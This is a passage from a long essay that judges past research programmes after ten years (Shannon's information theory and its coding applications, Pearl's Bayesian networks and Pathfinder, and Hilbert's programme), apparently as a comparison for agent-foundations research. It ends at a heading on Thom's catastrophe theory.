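The programme made clear internal progress, but mathematicians took some time to accept it. Joseph Doob, a leading probability theorist, reviewed Shannon's 1948 paper in 1949 and complained that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable" (review reprinted in full in the American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon*, 2016). Shannon had written for engineers, and his proofs had gaps. From 1953 Brockway McMillan, Aleksandr Khinchin, Amiel Feinstein and others supplied more rigorous proofs. Sherman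 (1959), reviewing Feinstein's *Foundations of Information Theory*, gives Khinchin much of the credit for making the subject respectable among American mathematicians by setting out clearly which questions were still open.

Doob (1959) remained sceptical in *Editorial*, a short piece published that March in the field's own journal. He found it striking that there were so few theoretical results, and even more extraordinary that putting the subject on a mathematical basis seemed to have no effect on its applications. He wondered whether the mathematics was irrelevant. The editorial came out a few months after the ten years ended, but it is as close to a ten-year verdict as one could hope to find. Doob was too harsh about the theory, because the central theorem was secure by then and Elias had extended it, but he was nearly right about the applications.

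Shannon's *The Bandwagon* (1956) reported that people were applying information theory in many other fields, including biology, psychology, linguistics, fundamental physics, economics and the theory of organisation. Shannon thought the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He expected some of these applications to prove useful, but only after slow experimental work. For example, experiments rather than theorems would have to establish whether a person ever behaves like an ideal decoder. He also warned that the field's prosperity could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems.

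A judge should heed the warning and discount most of this popularity, because many borrowers used Shannon's vocabulary without needing his theorems. Pierce, looking back, considered most papers on information theory up to 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. Soviet mathematicians' work is much better evidence. Sherman counted half a dozen to a dozen articles on the theory each year in a single Moscow journal. In 1958 Andrey Kolmogorov used entropy to show that certain random processes, which mathematicians had been unable to tell apart, differed in structure. The result concerns dynamical systems, a subject unrelated to telephony, and he could not have stated it without Shannon's definition.

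The judge would have found very little in the way of application. Forney recalls that engineering conventions in these years regularly held a session on progress in information theory, at which speakers tried to show that practical uses were near and mostly confirmed practical men in their belief that the theory would do nothing for them. He gives two reasons for the delay. The theorems did not tell anyone how to build a code, and real channels did not behave as the theorems assumed. Shannon's simplest models treat each error as independent of the last, whereas telephone lines and radio links tend to produce errors in bursts. (One speaker at a symposium described an otherwise very good channel whose errors came mainly from a noisy Coke machine near the receiver.)

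Even Bell's telephone circuits made almost no use of coding as late as 1970. Engineers had designed them for strong signals and narrow bandwidth, and coding helps much less under those conditions.

Pierce describes a more modest benefit, which he calls wisdom rather than knowledge. Once engineers knew the limits, they stopped proposing schemes that would have had to exceed them. This was of some practical use, but a strict judge would require a working system that needed the theory, and few such systems existed in 1958.

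The programme also had an impossibility theorem, since no code can transmit reliably at a rate above a channel's capacity. Turing's result ended the search for a general decision procedure, but this one came with a proof that every rate below capacity is achievable. Engineers therefore knew the limit and knew that they had not yet reached it.

A judge could therefore have concluded in 1958 that the theory was right and worth pursuing, despite the lack of applications. Shannon had defined channel capacity exactly and proved that codes could get as close to it as anyone liked, and anyone could calculate how far existing codes fell short. The judge did not need faith in basic research or examples of other theories that had found applications late. Under a rule that a programme must have an application by year ten, the judge would have wrongly rejected information theory.

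Timing was much harder to judge. Sherman wrote that the coding theorem would let people make full use of a noisy channel if they had enough computing equipment. Sherman was right that computing equipment was one obstacle, but nobody could tell from the theorem or the gap in decibels how long that obstacle would last. As the telephone circuits demonstrate, nobody could tell from them whether anyone would pay to close the gap either.

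### Space probes, rats and turbo codes

Codex, founded in 1962, was the first company to build a business on the new codes. It sold hundreds of decoders for channels with bursts of errors, but the business stayed small and Codex left it in 1970.

Coding was far better suited to spacecraft. The noise on a deep-space link fits Shannon's assumptions almost perfectly, bandwidth is plentiful, and power is scarce. The decoder stays on the ground, where it can be as large as necessary. Forney wrote that a decibel often cost millions of dollars on these links. The Mariner mission launched in 1964 sent back the first pictures from Mars without any coding.

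Pioneer 9 carried the first code into space in 1968, twenty years after Shannon's paper. It used a convolutional code, which a minicomputer on the ground decoded with a search method that Jack Wozencraft had devised soon after Elias's paper. The code saved 3.3 dB at an error rate of one bit in 200. A perfect code would save about 6.8 dB at that error rate, so Pioneer's code achieved nearly half of the possible saving. The Mariner probes of 1969 used a 32-bit code from the Reed–Muller family, which saved 2.2 dB.

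A workshop of communication engineers in St. Petersburg, Florida, in April 1971 became famous for a talk declaring coding dead. The speaker, coding theorist Ned Weldon, argued that he and his colleagues were a small, inbred group that had been cut off from reality for too long. His only slide showed rats that psychologists had crowded together in a pen. Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, waved an integrated circuit and answered that this was the future of coding.

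Costello and Forney think both men were partly right. Research on algebraic codes, which had dominated the 1960s, had reached diminishing returns. It had tried to make the codewords in a block differ in as many places as possible, which turned out not to be the way to approach capacity. But other methods were already doing better. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi had published a decoding algorithm for convolutional codes to help prove theorems. Jerry Heller, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then realised that it was practical with fairly short codes and could save about 6 dB. That still left a gap of about 5 dB, a factor of three in power, to Shannon's limit, so anyone at the workshop could have checked Weldon's claim against the limit and seen how much improvement was still possible.

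Jacobs and Viterbi's company, Linkabit, built a prototype decoder that filled a rack, and by about 1975 it had put one on a chip. NASA's standard code of the 1970s combined a convolutional code with a Reed–Solomon code, an algebraic type dating from 1960. It saved 7.3 dB and came within about 2.5 dB of the Shannon limit for its rate. According to *New Methods in Coding Theory* (2020), the Voyager missions used an extended version of the code from Golay's half-page paper on their way past Jupiter and Saturn. In 1973 Pierce still thought error-correcting codes were most useful in rare special cases, but by 1980 the compact disc used them.

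The last few decibels depended on low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had invented in about 1960. Like Hamming's code, they use checks that make the number of 1s in a group of bits even, but each group contains only a few of the thousands of bits in a block. The decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1. For each check, it revises the estimate for each bit using the estimates for the other bits in the group, and it repeats this until the estimates settle. Because the groups are small, the number of links between bits and checks grows only in proportion to the block length. Coding theorists largely forgot the work for more than thirty years.

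In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. Their encoder processes the message twice with a simple convolutional code, the second time with the bits shuffled. Two decoders take turns estimating the bits, and each passes the other only the new information it has produced about each bit. Researchers later recognised this procedure as a form of belief propagation, a method from artificial intelligence. The code came within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit for its rate. Many in the audience assumed that the inventors had made a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

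David MacKay and Daniel Spielman then independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. Later researchers simulated a version that came within 0.04 dB of the Shannon limit, and they only had to change Gallager's design to let some bits take part in more checks than others.

### How much of the wait was due to hardware

Forty-five years passed between Shannon's theorem and turbo codes. For roughly the first twelve, no known code could both approach Shannon's limit and be decoded by a machine, so faster computers alone would not have been enough. Gallager's codes existed from about 1960, but Costello and Forney consider them much too complex for the technology of the 1960s and 1970s. They find it harder to explain why coding theorists kept ignoring the codes until the mid-1990s.

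On this account, hardware was the main obstacle for about twenty of the forty-five years. The estimate is rough because the causes overlap. Slow computers made long codes hard to simulate, so researchers were less likely to discover how good Gallager's were. But the turbo code is strong evidence that hardware was not the only obstacle. It outperformed NASA's standard code by about 1.6 dB, though its decoder was about as complex, so engineers who could build the older decoder could have built the newer one.

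In 1981 Michael Tanner generalised Gallager's codes and explained that their decoders suited large-scale integrated circuits because many simple steps could run in parallel. Coding theorists largely overlooked his paper until Niclas Wiberg came across it while finishing his doctoral thesis in 1995.

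## Probabilistic graphical models, 1982 to 1992

Belief propagation, which coding theorists later recognised in turbo decoding, began as a way for computers to weigh uncertain evidence, such as a patient's symptoms. It belongs to the theory of probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertain facts as the nodes of a graph, with an arrow wherever one fact depends directly on another. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, started the programme with a four-page paper in August 1982. Ten years later, the programme had produced a tested system for medical diagnosis. About twenty years after that, deep learning replaced graphical models at the centre of artificial intelligence.

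### Expert systems and uncertainty

An expert system gives advice in a specialised field, using knowledge its builders collected from human experts. As Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani recount in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992), the first medical systems used probability theory, and several made more accurate diagnoses than experienced physicians. These systems made the drastically simplifying assumption that, among patients with the same disease, each symptom occurs independently of the others. In the early 1970s critics argued that this assumption would cause unacceptable errors in larger fields. One group found that a system became much less accurate as the number of symptoms grew.

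The obvious alternative is to list the probability of every possible combination of facts. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. An expert would have to estimate 1,048,575 probabilities, and the last would follow because they all add up to 1.

Many builders gave up on probability and invented their own rules. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections and meningitis, attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each if–then rule. Heckerman and colleagues illustrate this method's weakness with a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation inside the abdomen, suggests appendicitis with a factor of 0.7. Under this rule, any evidence of peritonitis makes appendicitis more likely. But if the evidence is vaginal bleeding, the patient may have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which would explain the peritonitis and make appendicitis less likely.

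In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, Pearl blamed such rules on a "myth" that computers could not reason about uncertainty without distorting the laws of probability. He proposed keeping the laws and organising the calculation better.

### A graph instead of a table

Pearl later explained on the website Edge that the idea was to model the disease and its symptoms rather than an expert's procedure. Most facts in such a model depend directly on only a few others. If each of twenty yes-or-no variables depends directly on at most three others, an expert has to give at most 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 probabilities per variable, one for each combination of the others' values, and at most 160 for the whole network.

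Those 160 numbers determine the other million, because the probability of any complete combination is the product of twenty probabilities, one for each variable given its direct causes. But if the graph is missing an arrow for a real dependence, it will give wrong answers even if every number in it is right.

Pearl called these graphs Bayesian networks. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. In it, he comes home and wants to know whether his family is out before he tries the doors. His wife often turns on an outdoor light when she leaves. The dog goes into the yard when nobody is home or when it has bowel trouble, and if it is there, he will probably hear it bark.

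| Variable | Direct causes | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Family out | none | 0.15 |
| Bowel problem | none | 0.01 |
| Light on | family out | 0.6 if the family is out, 0.05 if not |
| Dog out | family out, bowel problem | 0.99 with both causes, 0.90 with only the family out, 0.97 with only a bowel problem, 0.3 with neither |
| Bark heard | dog out | 0.7 if the dog is out, 0.01 if not |

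The network needs ten numbers, while a full table for five variables would need 31. Suppose that the light is on and Charniak hears no bark. In belief propagation, each node does a small calculation and passes the result to its neighbours:

1. The bark node passes two numbers to the dog node. Silence has a probability of 0.3 if the dog is out and 0.99 if she is in.
2. The dog node allows for the small chance of a bowel problem. The dog is out with probability 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.901 if the family is out, and 0.307 if the family is home. Silence therefore has a probability of 0.901 × 0.3 + 0.099 × 0.99 = 0.368 if the family is out, and 0.778 if not. The dog node passes these two numbers to the family node.
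3. The light node passes 0.6 and 0.05 to the family node.
4. The family node multiplies everything together. "Out" gets 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.033, and "home" gets 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.778 = 0.033. The two are equal, so the chance that the family is out is one half.

Messages also travel downwards. The dog node uses what the light implies about the family to calculate the chance that the dog is in the yard. If the family node passed down its new estimate of one half instead, the silence would count twice, because that estimate already includes it. The calculated chance would then be 32%, when the correct figure is 43%.

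Pearl saw that such double counting could go on forever, with two nodes repeatedly strengthening each other's estimates. In his scheme, each node keeps evidence from above separate from evidence from below, and never sends a neighbour's own evidence back to it. He proved that on a tree, where each node has at most one direct cause, new evidence spreads through the network in a single pass and leaves every node with the correct probability. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, by Kim and Pearl, extends the scheme to allow several causes for one finding. Charniak's example needs this extension because the dog has two possible reasons to be outside.

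The network also deals correctly with competing explanations, which certainty factors could not do. If Charniak sees the dog in the yard, the chance that she has a bowel problem is 2.5%. If he then learns that the family is out, it falls to 1.1%, because their absence could also explain why she is in the yard. Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, which Charniak considered the best summary of the method, gives a general rule for reading such relationships off the graph. Under this rule, two effects of a common cause are related until one learns the cause, while two independent causes of a common effect become related only when one learns something about the effect.

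### Loops and the cost of exact answers

Pearl's guarantee fails if the graph contains a loop, meaning two different routes between the same pair of nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. This is a serious restriction in medicine, where two diseases may share both a risk factor and a symptom.

In 1988 two statisticians, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, published an exact method for any network. It links all the direct causes of each node to one another, drops the arrowheads, and adds further links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it. The variables then fall into overlapping clusters that form a tree, and messages pass between clusters much as they pass between nodes in Pearl's scheme. The drawback is that large clusters need enormous tables. A cluster of ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 entries, and one of forty needs about a trillion.

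The paper appeared with comments on the method from other statisticians. Frank Kelly thought the best argument for probability would be a demonstration that it could be made to work. Frank Critchley was impressed but worried that users would trust the program's precise-looking answers. "What naive user is going to argue when 0.78653 flashes up?" he asked. He counted 1,161 independent numbers in a 25-node network for diagnosing disorders of a single muscle, expected later networks to need up to a million, and thought nobody could know so many probabilities precisely.

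Gregory Cooper then proved, in a paper published in 1990, that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so the problem of large clusters probably has no general solution. NP-hard means that exact inference is at least as hard as deciding whether a true-or-false formula can be made true, a problem Stephen Cook had studied in 1971. One can turn any such formula into a network by treating each variable as a coin toss and each "and", "or" and "not" as a node. The formula can be made true exactly when the final node has a probability above zero of being true. A fast method of exact inference for every network would therefore also solve Cook's problem quickly.

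Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case. In *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, Suermondt and Cooper stress that it applies to unrestricted networks and that some types of network remain manageable. Charniak reported that, in practice, some networks with only tens of nodes took too long, while others with thousands ran in acceptable time.

### Pathfinder

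Pathfinder was the most careful early test of the method. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began building this expert system in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. It covers more than 60 diseases and over 100 visible features. A misdiagnosis can be lethal, for example if a pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis, an infection that usually clears up by itself.

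The team's first version used logical rules, and its irrelevant questions annoyed their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. They considered fuzzy logic, which works with vague terms such as "rare", but found that one specialist used "rare" for up to five cells in a given area and another for up to ten. A version that used Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to probability, satisfied Nathwani. Without telling him, the team then replaced it with the simple probability model of the 1960s. After a few cases he exclaimed that the program had become much more accurate.

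*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared this simple model, Pathfinder 1, with a Bayesian network, Pathfinder 2. The network contained 74,854 probabilities, but the software could derive most of them from others. Nathwani had to supply only 13,736, fewer than the 16,620 he had given for the simple model.

They tested both versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, which were probably harder than average. A general pathologist examined the slides and entered the features she saw. Nathwani looked only at her list and rated the probabilities from each version without knowing which version had produced them. His own probabilities for each case served as the standard of correctness. To measure how much the errors mattered, he valued each possible misdiagnosis in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

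| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases in which the best diagnosis matched his | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the network was worth about $6,000 more per case. The team estimated that this repaid the forty extra hours of work after three cases.

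The result is less decisive than the last row suggests. The difference in losses comes from a handful of cases, and a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Nathwani also supplied the program's knowledge, the values and the standard, so the test could show that the program agreed with him but not that it ever did better. Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the patient's true disease as the standard because, in an earlier study that did, the general pathologist's mistakes in recognising features had completely hidden the difference between the two versions. For an ordinary user, recognising features more accurately may therefore have mattered more than improving the program's reasoning.

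The graph accounted for only part of the improvement. Nathwani rated the network clearly higher in 12 cases, and he and Heckerman attributed the difference in eight of these at least partly to how the network treated dependencies. In five of the eight, the benefit was indirect, because the network had let Nathwani answer easier questions when he supplied the probabilities. He had also learned more about some features since the team built Pathfinder 1.

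### The verdict in August 1992

A judge could easily have found internal progress. In ten years the programme had gone from trees to arbitrary networks, and it had a textbook and a theorem about its own limits. The theorem showed that no exact method could be fast on every network, assuming that no fast method exists for Cook's formulas, which was still unproved in 1992. It did not affect the many networks that people could already use.

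Outside adoption was good among statisticians but weaker in AI. Eric Horvitz, one of Pathfinder's builders, recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that at a 1985 conference on uncertainty, people who shared Pearl's outlook seemed to be outside the mainstream of AI. Charniak wrote in 1991 that the ideas had not spread much beyond the researchers responsible for them, and he suspected that people found them too hard. Heckerman and colleagues acknowledged in 1992 that certainty factors were still the most popular way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. The best evidence of outside adoption is the work of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, statisticians who built their algorithm on the same kind of graph. Their interest also lasted. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) reviewed a growing body of work a year after the ten years ended.

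The programme also had a small application. In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling Intellipath, a commercial version of Pathfinder, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992. But the team had only recently added the latest version of Pathfinder to the product, so most customers had probably used the simple model, which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted had proposed for medical diagnosis in 1959. Clinical trials were still to come. A strict judge would count Intellipath as a success for probability and Pathfinder 2 as a promising test of Pearl's networks.

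On this evidence, the judge could have called the theory right and worth funding. Information theory had a stronger central theorem at the same age, but Pearl's programme was closer to practical use. Its founders had the advantage of trying to repair existing programs. They had computers to run their methods on and experts such as Nathwani who could tell them when an answer was wrong.

### Starting the clock in 1921

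The wait is much longer if the programme began with Sewall Wright, a geneticist at the US Department of Agriculture. In *Correlation and Causation* (1921), Wright drew arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a number for its strength. To predict the correlation between two traits, he multiplied the numbers along each route between them and added the products. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter cite him as a predecessor. The Pathfinder test came seventy years after Wright's paper. Counted from 1921, the programme would be one of the slowest successes a defender of patient research could cite.

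However, Wright was working on a different problem. He wanted to measure how strongly known causes act across a population, and he assumed that their effects add up. Pearl wanted a machine to revise its beliefs about a single case as evidence came in, which requires an algorithm and a computer. Wright had also applied his method to corn and hog prices by 1925, so even someone judging it in 1931 would have found an application.

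The stronger reason to reject 1921 as the starting date is that nobody spent the next seventy years trying to get from Wright's diagrams to machine reasoning. The longer count does, however, include earlier work that Pearl relied on. He could develop the theory in ten years because he inherited ideas from several fields, and Charniak called Bayesian networks "a product of many hands".

### Turbo codes and the Turing Award

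Microsoft hired Heckerman and Horvitz soon after the Pathfinder work and used Bayesian networks in the Windows 95 printer troubleshooters. Users answered questions about symptoms and the programs suggested likely faults, much as Pathfinder suggested diagnoses for diseased lymph nodes.

A more surprising use came from coding theory. *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm* (McEliece, MacKay and Cheng, 1998) represented a turbo code as a Bayesian network. The encoder processes each message twice, so the network has many loops. The paper applied Pearl's rules as if the loops did not exist and obtained the turbo decoder step for step. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's exact method would have been infeasible, because the network for the original turbo code has a cluster of 16,384 variables.

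Pearl's proof did not cover loops, so the discovery could not explain why turbo decoding works so well. McEliece and colleagues hoped that someone would find the missing theorem. Kelly had suggested in 1988 that repeating the calculation around the loops might give good approximations, though he mentioned that it might never settle. Engineers had now found a case in which the calculation usually settled.

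Pearl's theory showed that people had invented the same method several times under different names, and it gave engineers a routine way to derive decoders for new codes. It does not deserve credit for the invention of turbo codes, since his algorithm was almost unknown to information theorists at the time, and Gallager's decoder had used a form of it two decades before Pearl.

In March 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Pearl the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The announcement in *Communications of the ACM* also cited his later work on cause and effect. According to the news report *Artificial intelligence pioneer wins A.M. Turing Award* (2012), the ACM called his work the "standard method" for handling uncertainty in computer systems, with uses from medical diagnosis to the analysis of gene activity. Adnan Darwiche's review article *Bayesian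 Networks* likewise describes interest from scientists and engineers in many fields.

### A success that others overtook

Later in 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning adjusts millions or billions of numbers to fit examples, and nobody has to decide in advance what each number represents or draw a graph of causes. Within a few years it had become the main approach to AI, and in 2019 three of its pioneers received the 2018 Turing Award. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and engineers can't point to a node in them for "dog out" or "Hodgkin's disease".

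Pearl's programme still achieved what he set out to do in 1982, which was to show that computers could reason about uncertainty without breaking the laws of probability. No later work has refuted its theorems, and it produced two decades of useful applications. Parts of the theory are still in use. The 5G mobile standard protects data with codes of Gallager's type, which phones decode using simplified forms of belief propagation. In 2025, IBM researchers proposed a variant of belief propagation for correcting errors in quantum computers. By the standards of a ten-year review, the programme is a success.

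The programme did less well as a foundation for AI as a whole, the role that matters for the comparison with agent foundations. Soares cited Pearl's work to argue against Cannell's view that AI runs on approximations and has no deeper theory. Soares was right about expert systems, but AI then moved on to systems that Pearl's theory describes poorly and that are much closer to what Cannell had in mind. The judge in 1992 could not have predicted this change even by checking every theorem and every Pathfinder case, because it depended on what other people would choose to build.

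## Two abandoned programmes in mathematics: Hilbert's programme and catastrophe theory

The programmes reviewed so far all succeeded, at least by their founders' standards, but two others in mathematics fell short of their aims. David Hilbert's attempt to prove mathematics free of contradiction had run for almost ten years when Kurt Gödel proved it could not work as planned. Catastrophe theory, which René Thom set out in 1972, had a sound central theorem, but most of its celebrated applications to human behaviour failed.

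### What Hilbert wanted to prove

Around 1900 mathematicians found contradictions in the theory of infinite sets. In the best-known one, the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself exactly when it does not. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer thought mathematicians should stop reasoning about infinite collections as if they were complete, which would have meant giving up a good deal of ordinary calculus. In 1921 Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, took Brouwer's side. Hilbert replied that July with three talks in Hamburg.

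The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes a two-part plan. Mathematicians would first write all of mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and mechanical rules, so that every proof became a finite string of symbols. They would then prove that no such string ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This proof could use only "finitary" reasoning, which Hilbert considered too elementary to doubt.

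Finitary reasoning deals with concrete signs, such as rows of strokes. Anyone can see that 11 followed by 111 makes the same row as 111 followed by 11. The claim that a prime number lies between two given numbers is also finitary, because one could check every number in the range. A claim is not finitary if it says that a number of some kind exists but sets no limit on where to look. Hilbert accepted general claims only in the sense that they hold for whichever numeral one is given.

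The consistency of mathematics is a general claim of this sort. It means that, for any given string of symbols, that string is not a proof of 0 = 1. Hilbert could therefore hope to justify reasoning about the infinite without relying on such reasoning. Weyl objected that consistency does not guarantee truth. Part of Hilbert's eventual answer was that a consistent system cannot prove a false sum. If it proved that 2 + 2 = 5, a simple calculation in the same system would prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, and the system would be inconsistent.

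### A decade of apparent progress

Hilbert's main tool was the epsilon substitution method, which Richard Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, presents as a way of eliminating the infinite from formal proofs. The infinite enters a proof through phrases such as "there is a number with property A". Hilbert introduced a symbol, εA, for a number that has property A if any number does, so that the phrase becomes "εA has property A". A single proof contains only finitely many of these symbols, and one can try to replace them with ordinary numbers:

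1. Set every ε-symbol to 0.
2. The proof relies on axioms of the form "if *t* has property A, then εA has property A", where *t* stands for some particular number. Check each of these by calculation.
3. If one is false, then *t* has property A and the current value of εA does not. Change εA to *t* and check again.
4. Once all of them are true, the whole proof has turned into a list of true statements about particular numbers. It cannot end in 0 = 1.

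Property A may itself contain ε-symbols, so correcting one value can make another wrong. Hilbert's group needed a finitary proof that the corrections always end.

In 1924 Wilhelm Ackermann, Hilbert's student, published a proof that he hoped would cover analysis, the theory of the real numbers on which calculus rests. The proof contained an error, though Zach's thesis, *Hilbert's Finitism*, still treats it as a milestone. John von Neumann produced a correct proof in 1925, but for a system without the axiom of induction. That axiom lets one prove a statement for every natural number by proving it for 0 and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Little number theory is possible without it. Ackermann then devised a new version of the substitution method.

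In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that Ackermann and von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory. He said that a consistency proof for analysis lacked only an elementary finiteness theorem of arithmetic.

### How Gödel's theorem blocks the aim

Gödel, a young logician in Vienna, announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. Von Neumann was in the audience. He soon wrote to Gödel with a corollary about consistency, which Gödel had already found for himself. This was the second incompleteness theorem, and it applies to any formal system T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The argument runs roughly as follows:

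1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers. In particular, "T is consistent" becomes an arithmetical sentence, Con, according to which no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1.
2. Use a diagonal construction, much like the one Turing later applied to machines, to write a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G".
3. Suppose T did prove G. Anyone can confirm by calculation that a given proof is correct, and T is strong enough to carry out such calculations, so T would also prove "T proves G". That contradicts G. If T is consistent, it therefore does not prove G.
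4. The reasoning in step 3 is simple enough to write out as a formal proof inside T. So T proves "if Con, then G".
5. If T also proved Con, it would prove G, and by step 3 a consistent system does not. A consistent T therefore cannot prove Con.

Hilbert wanted to certify the whole of mathematics using a small and safe part of it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem undermined this plan because if a system T cannot prove its own consistency, a small part of T cannot prove it either. A system's proof of its own consistency would have offered little reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent.

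The argument assumes that all finitary reasoning can be written out inside T, but nobody could prove this because Hilbert had never defined "finitary" exactly. Gödel's paper explicitly left open the possibility of finitary methods that go beyond T. Bernays, Hilbert's assistant, told Gödel in January 1931 that the question was "in no way" settled, while von Neumann thought it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that ordinary arithmetic can express all the methods Hilbert's group had counted as finitary before Gödel.

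### The review in 1931

Hilbert gave his talks in July 1921 and published them in 1922, so the ten years end in 1931 or 1932, just after Gödel's paper. Few programmes produce such a clear result within ten years. Someone judging the programme in 1931 would have had to mention Bernays's doubt, but could already have said that the original aim very probably could not be achieved.

A judge reporting in the summer of 1930 would have viewed Hilbert's programme much more favourably. It had an exact goal and a method, and Hilbert had said that number theory was finished and analysis nearly so. On the test of internal progress, it would have looked better than information theory did in 1958.

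Much of that progress was illusory. After Gödel's theorem gave him a reason to look, von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's second procedure. *The Practice of Finitism* (Zach, 2001) also places the discovery of the flaw only after Gödel's result. Some of the world's best logicians had relied on the flawed proof for about three years. They were not generally careless, since von Neumann had corrected Ackermann's first attempt. But they expected the result to be true, and nothing outside the programme depended on it, so no failure elsewhere exposed the error.

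The programme also did well on outside adoption, which led to its failure. Gödel did not belong to Hilbert's group, but he needed its exact notion of a formal proof to state his theorems. According to Zach (2006), he found them while trying to prove the consistency of analysis, which was Hilbert's own problem.

Hilbert's programme had no application. The closest thing to one would have been mathematicians using its result to decide whether to keep working with infinite methods, but most carried on without waiting for it.

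### Gentzen and the smaller programmes

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. His proof does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because it uses one principle that arithmetic cannot prove, which is that a certain kind of countdown always ends. A simple example of a countdown is a counter that shows two numbers. Each move either lowers the second number or lowers the first and resets the second to any value, however large. The countdown must end, although nobody can say at the start how many moves it will take. Gentzen assumed that every countdown also ends in ε<sub>0</sub>, an ordering that nests this idea to every finite depth.

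Gentzen assigned every formal proof a position in this ordering. He showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a lower position. A single contradiction would therefore produce an endless sequence of descending positions, which the principle rules out. The rest of the argument is finitary. In 1940 Ackermann used the same principle to prove that the corrections in the substitution method for arithmetic eventually stop. The real difficulty therefore lay in the "elementary" kind of theorem that Hilbert had thought of as a detail.

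Gentzen called his principle "indisputable". It concerns finite expressions, and most people who understand it find it obvious, but someone who seriously doubted arithmetic would have little reason to accept it. Zach describes the infinite as returning to proof theory indirectly.

Proof theory, the mathematical study of formal proofs, grew out of Hilbert's programme. Its researchers measure a formal system's strength by how far induction must extend beyond the natural numbers to prove the system consistent. They also look for reductions, which show that a system with infinite objects proves no more statements of a certain kind than a much weaker system does. Solomon Feferman used these results to argue that most, if not all, of the mathematics scientists use can be done in systems that have such reductions.

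Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed, starts from a known theorem and works back to the axioms it needs. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool for studying infinite-dimensional spaces, needs only a system called WKL<sub>0</sub>, which allows reasoning about infinite sets. If WKL<sub>0</sub> proves a statement of the form "for every number *x* there is a number *y* such that…", where simple arithmetic can check the rest, then primitive recursive arithmetic proves it too. Many philosophers equate primitive recursive arithmetic with Hilbert's finitary reasoning, and on that view this part of mathematics has the finitary justification Hilbert wanted.

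### Refuted or partly fulfilled?

Most logicians think Gödel refuted Hilbert's programme. Craig Smoryński argued that the first incompleteness theorem alone was enough. Hilbert wanted every finitary statement provable by infinite methods to be provable by finitary methods too. Gödel's sentence G, for the system of finitary mathematics, is a counterexample. G is the finitary statement that no number is the code of a certain proof, and stronger mathematics can prove it but finitary mathematics cannot.

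Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only a guarantee that infinite methods never *contradict* finitary ones. He also pointed out that T can prove some unusual formulas that express "T is consistent". This second point is correct but does not help much, because those formulas depend on notions of provability that Hilbert would probably have rejected.

*Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach, 2005) takes the middle position that the programme could not succeed as originally conceived but had many partial successes. Those successes are real, but they serve a different aim. Hilbert wanted to settle the foundations of mathematics once and for all, whereas researchers in reverse mathematics ask how much of mathematics finitary methods can justify. Nobody asked that in 1921, when the expected answer was "all of it". Anyone judging the programme should credit the later work to the people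 who changed the question, and still record that the original question had a disappointing answer.

The by-products of Hilbert's programme are a stronger argument for it than its partial fulfilment. They include proof theory, Gödel's proof that the standard rules of logic are complete, Gentzen's systems for writing formal proofs, and Church and Turing's answer to the decision problem. The programme led to these results because, to ask whether mathematics is consistent, Hilbert's group had to define formulas, rules and proofs exactly, and others used the same definitions to prove other things.

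By-products are nevertheless an awkward argument for funding a programme. Someone who supported Hilbert in 1921 to make mathematics certain would have helped produce the theory of computation, which is far more useful. But nobody could have promised this in 1921, and the supporter would still not have had the certainty they needed. People can also easily overestimate how often failed programmes leave something valuable behind, because they remember the ones that did.

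### Thom's classification

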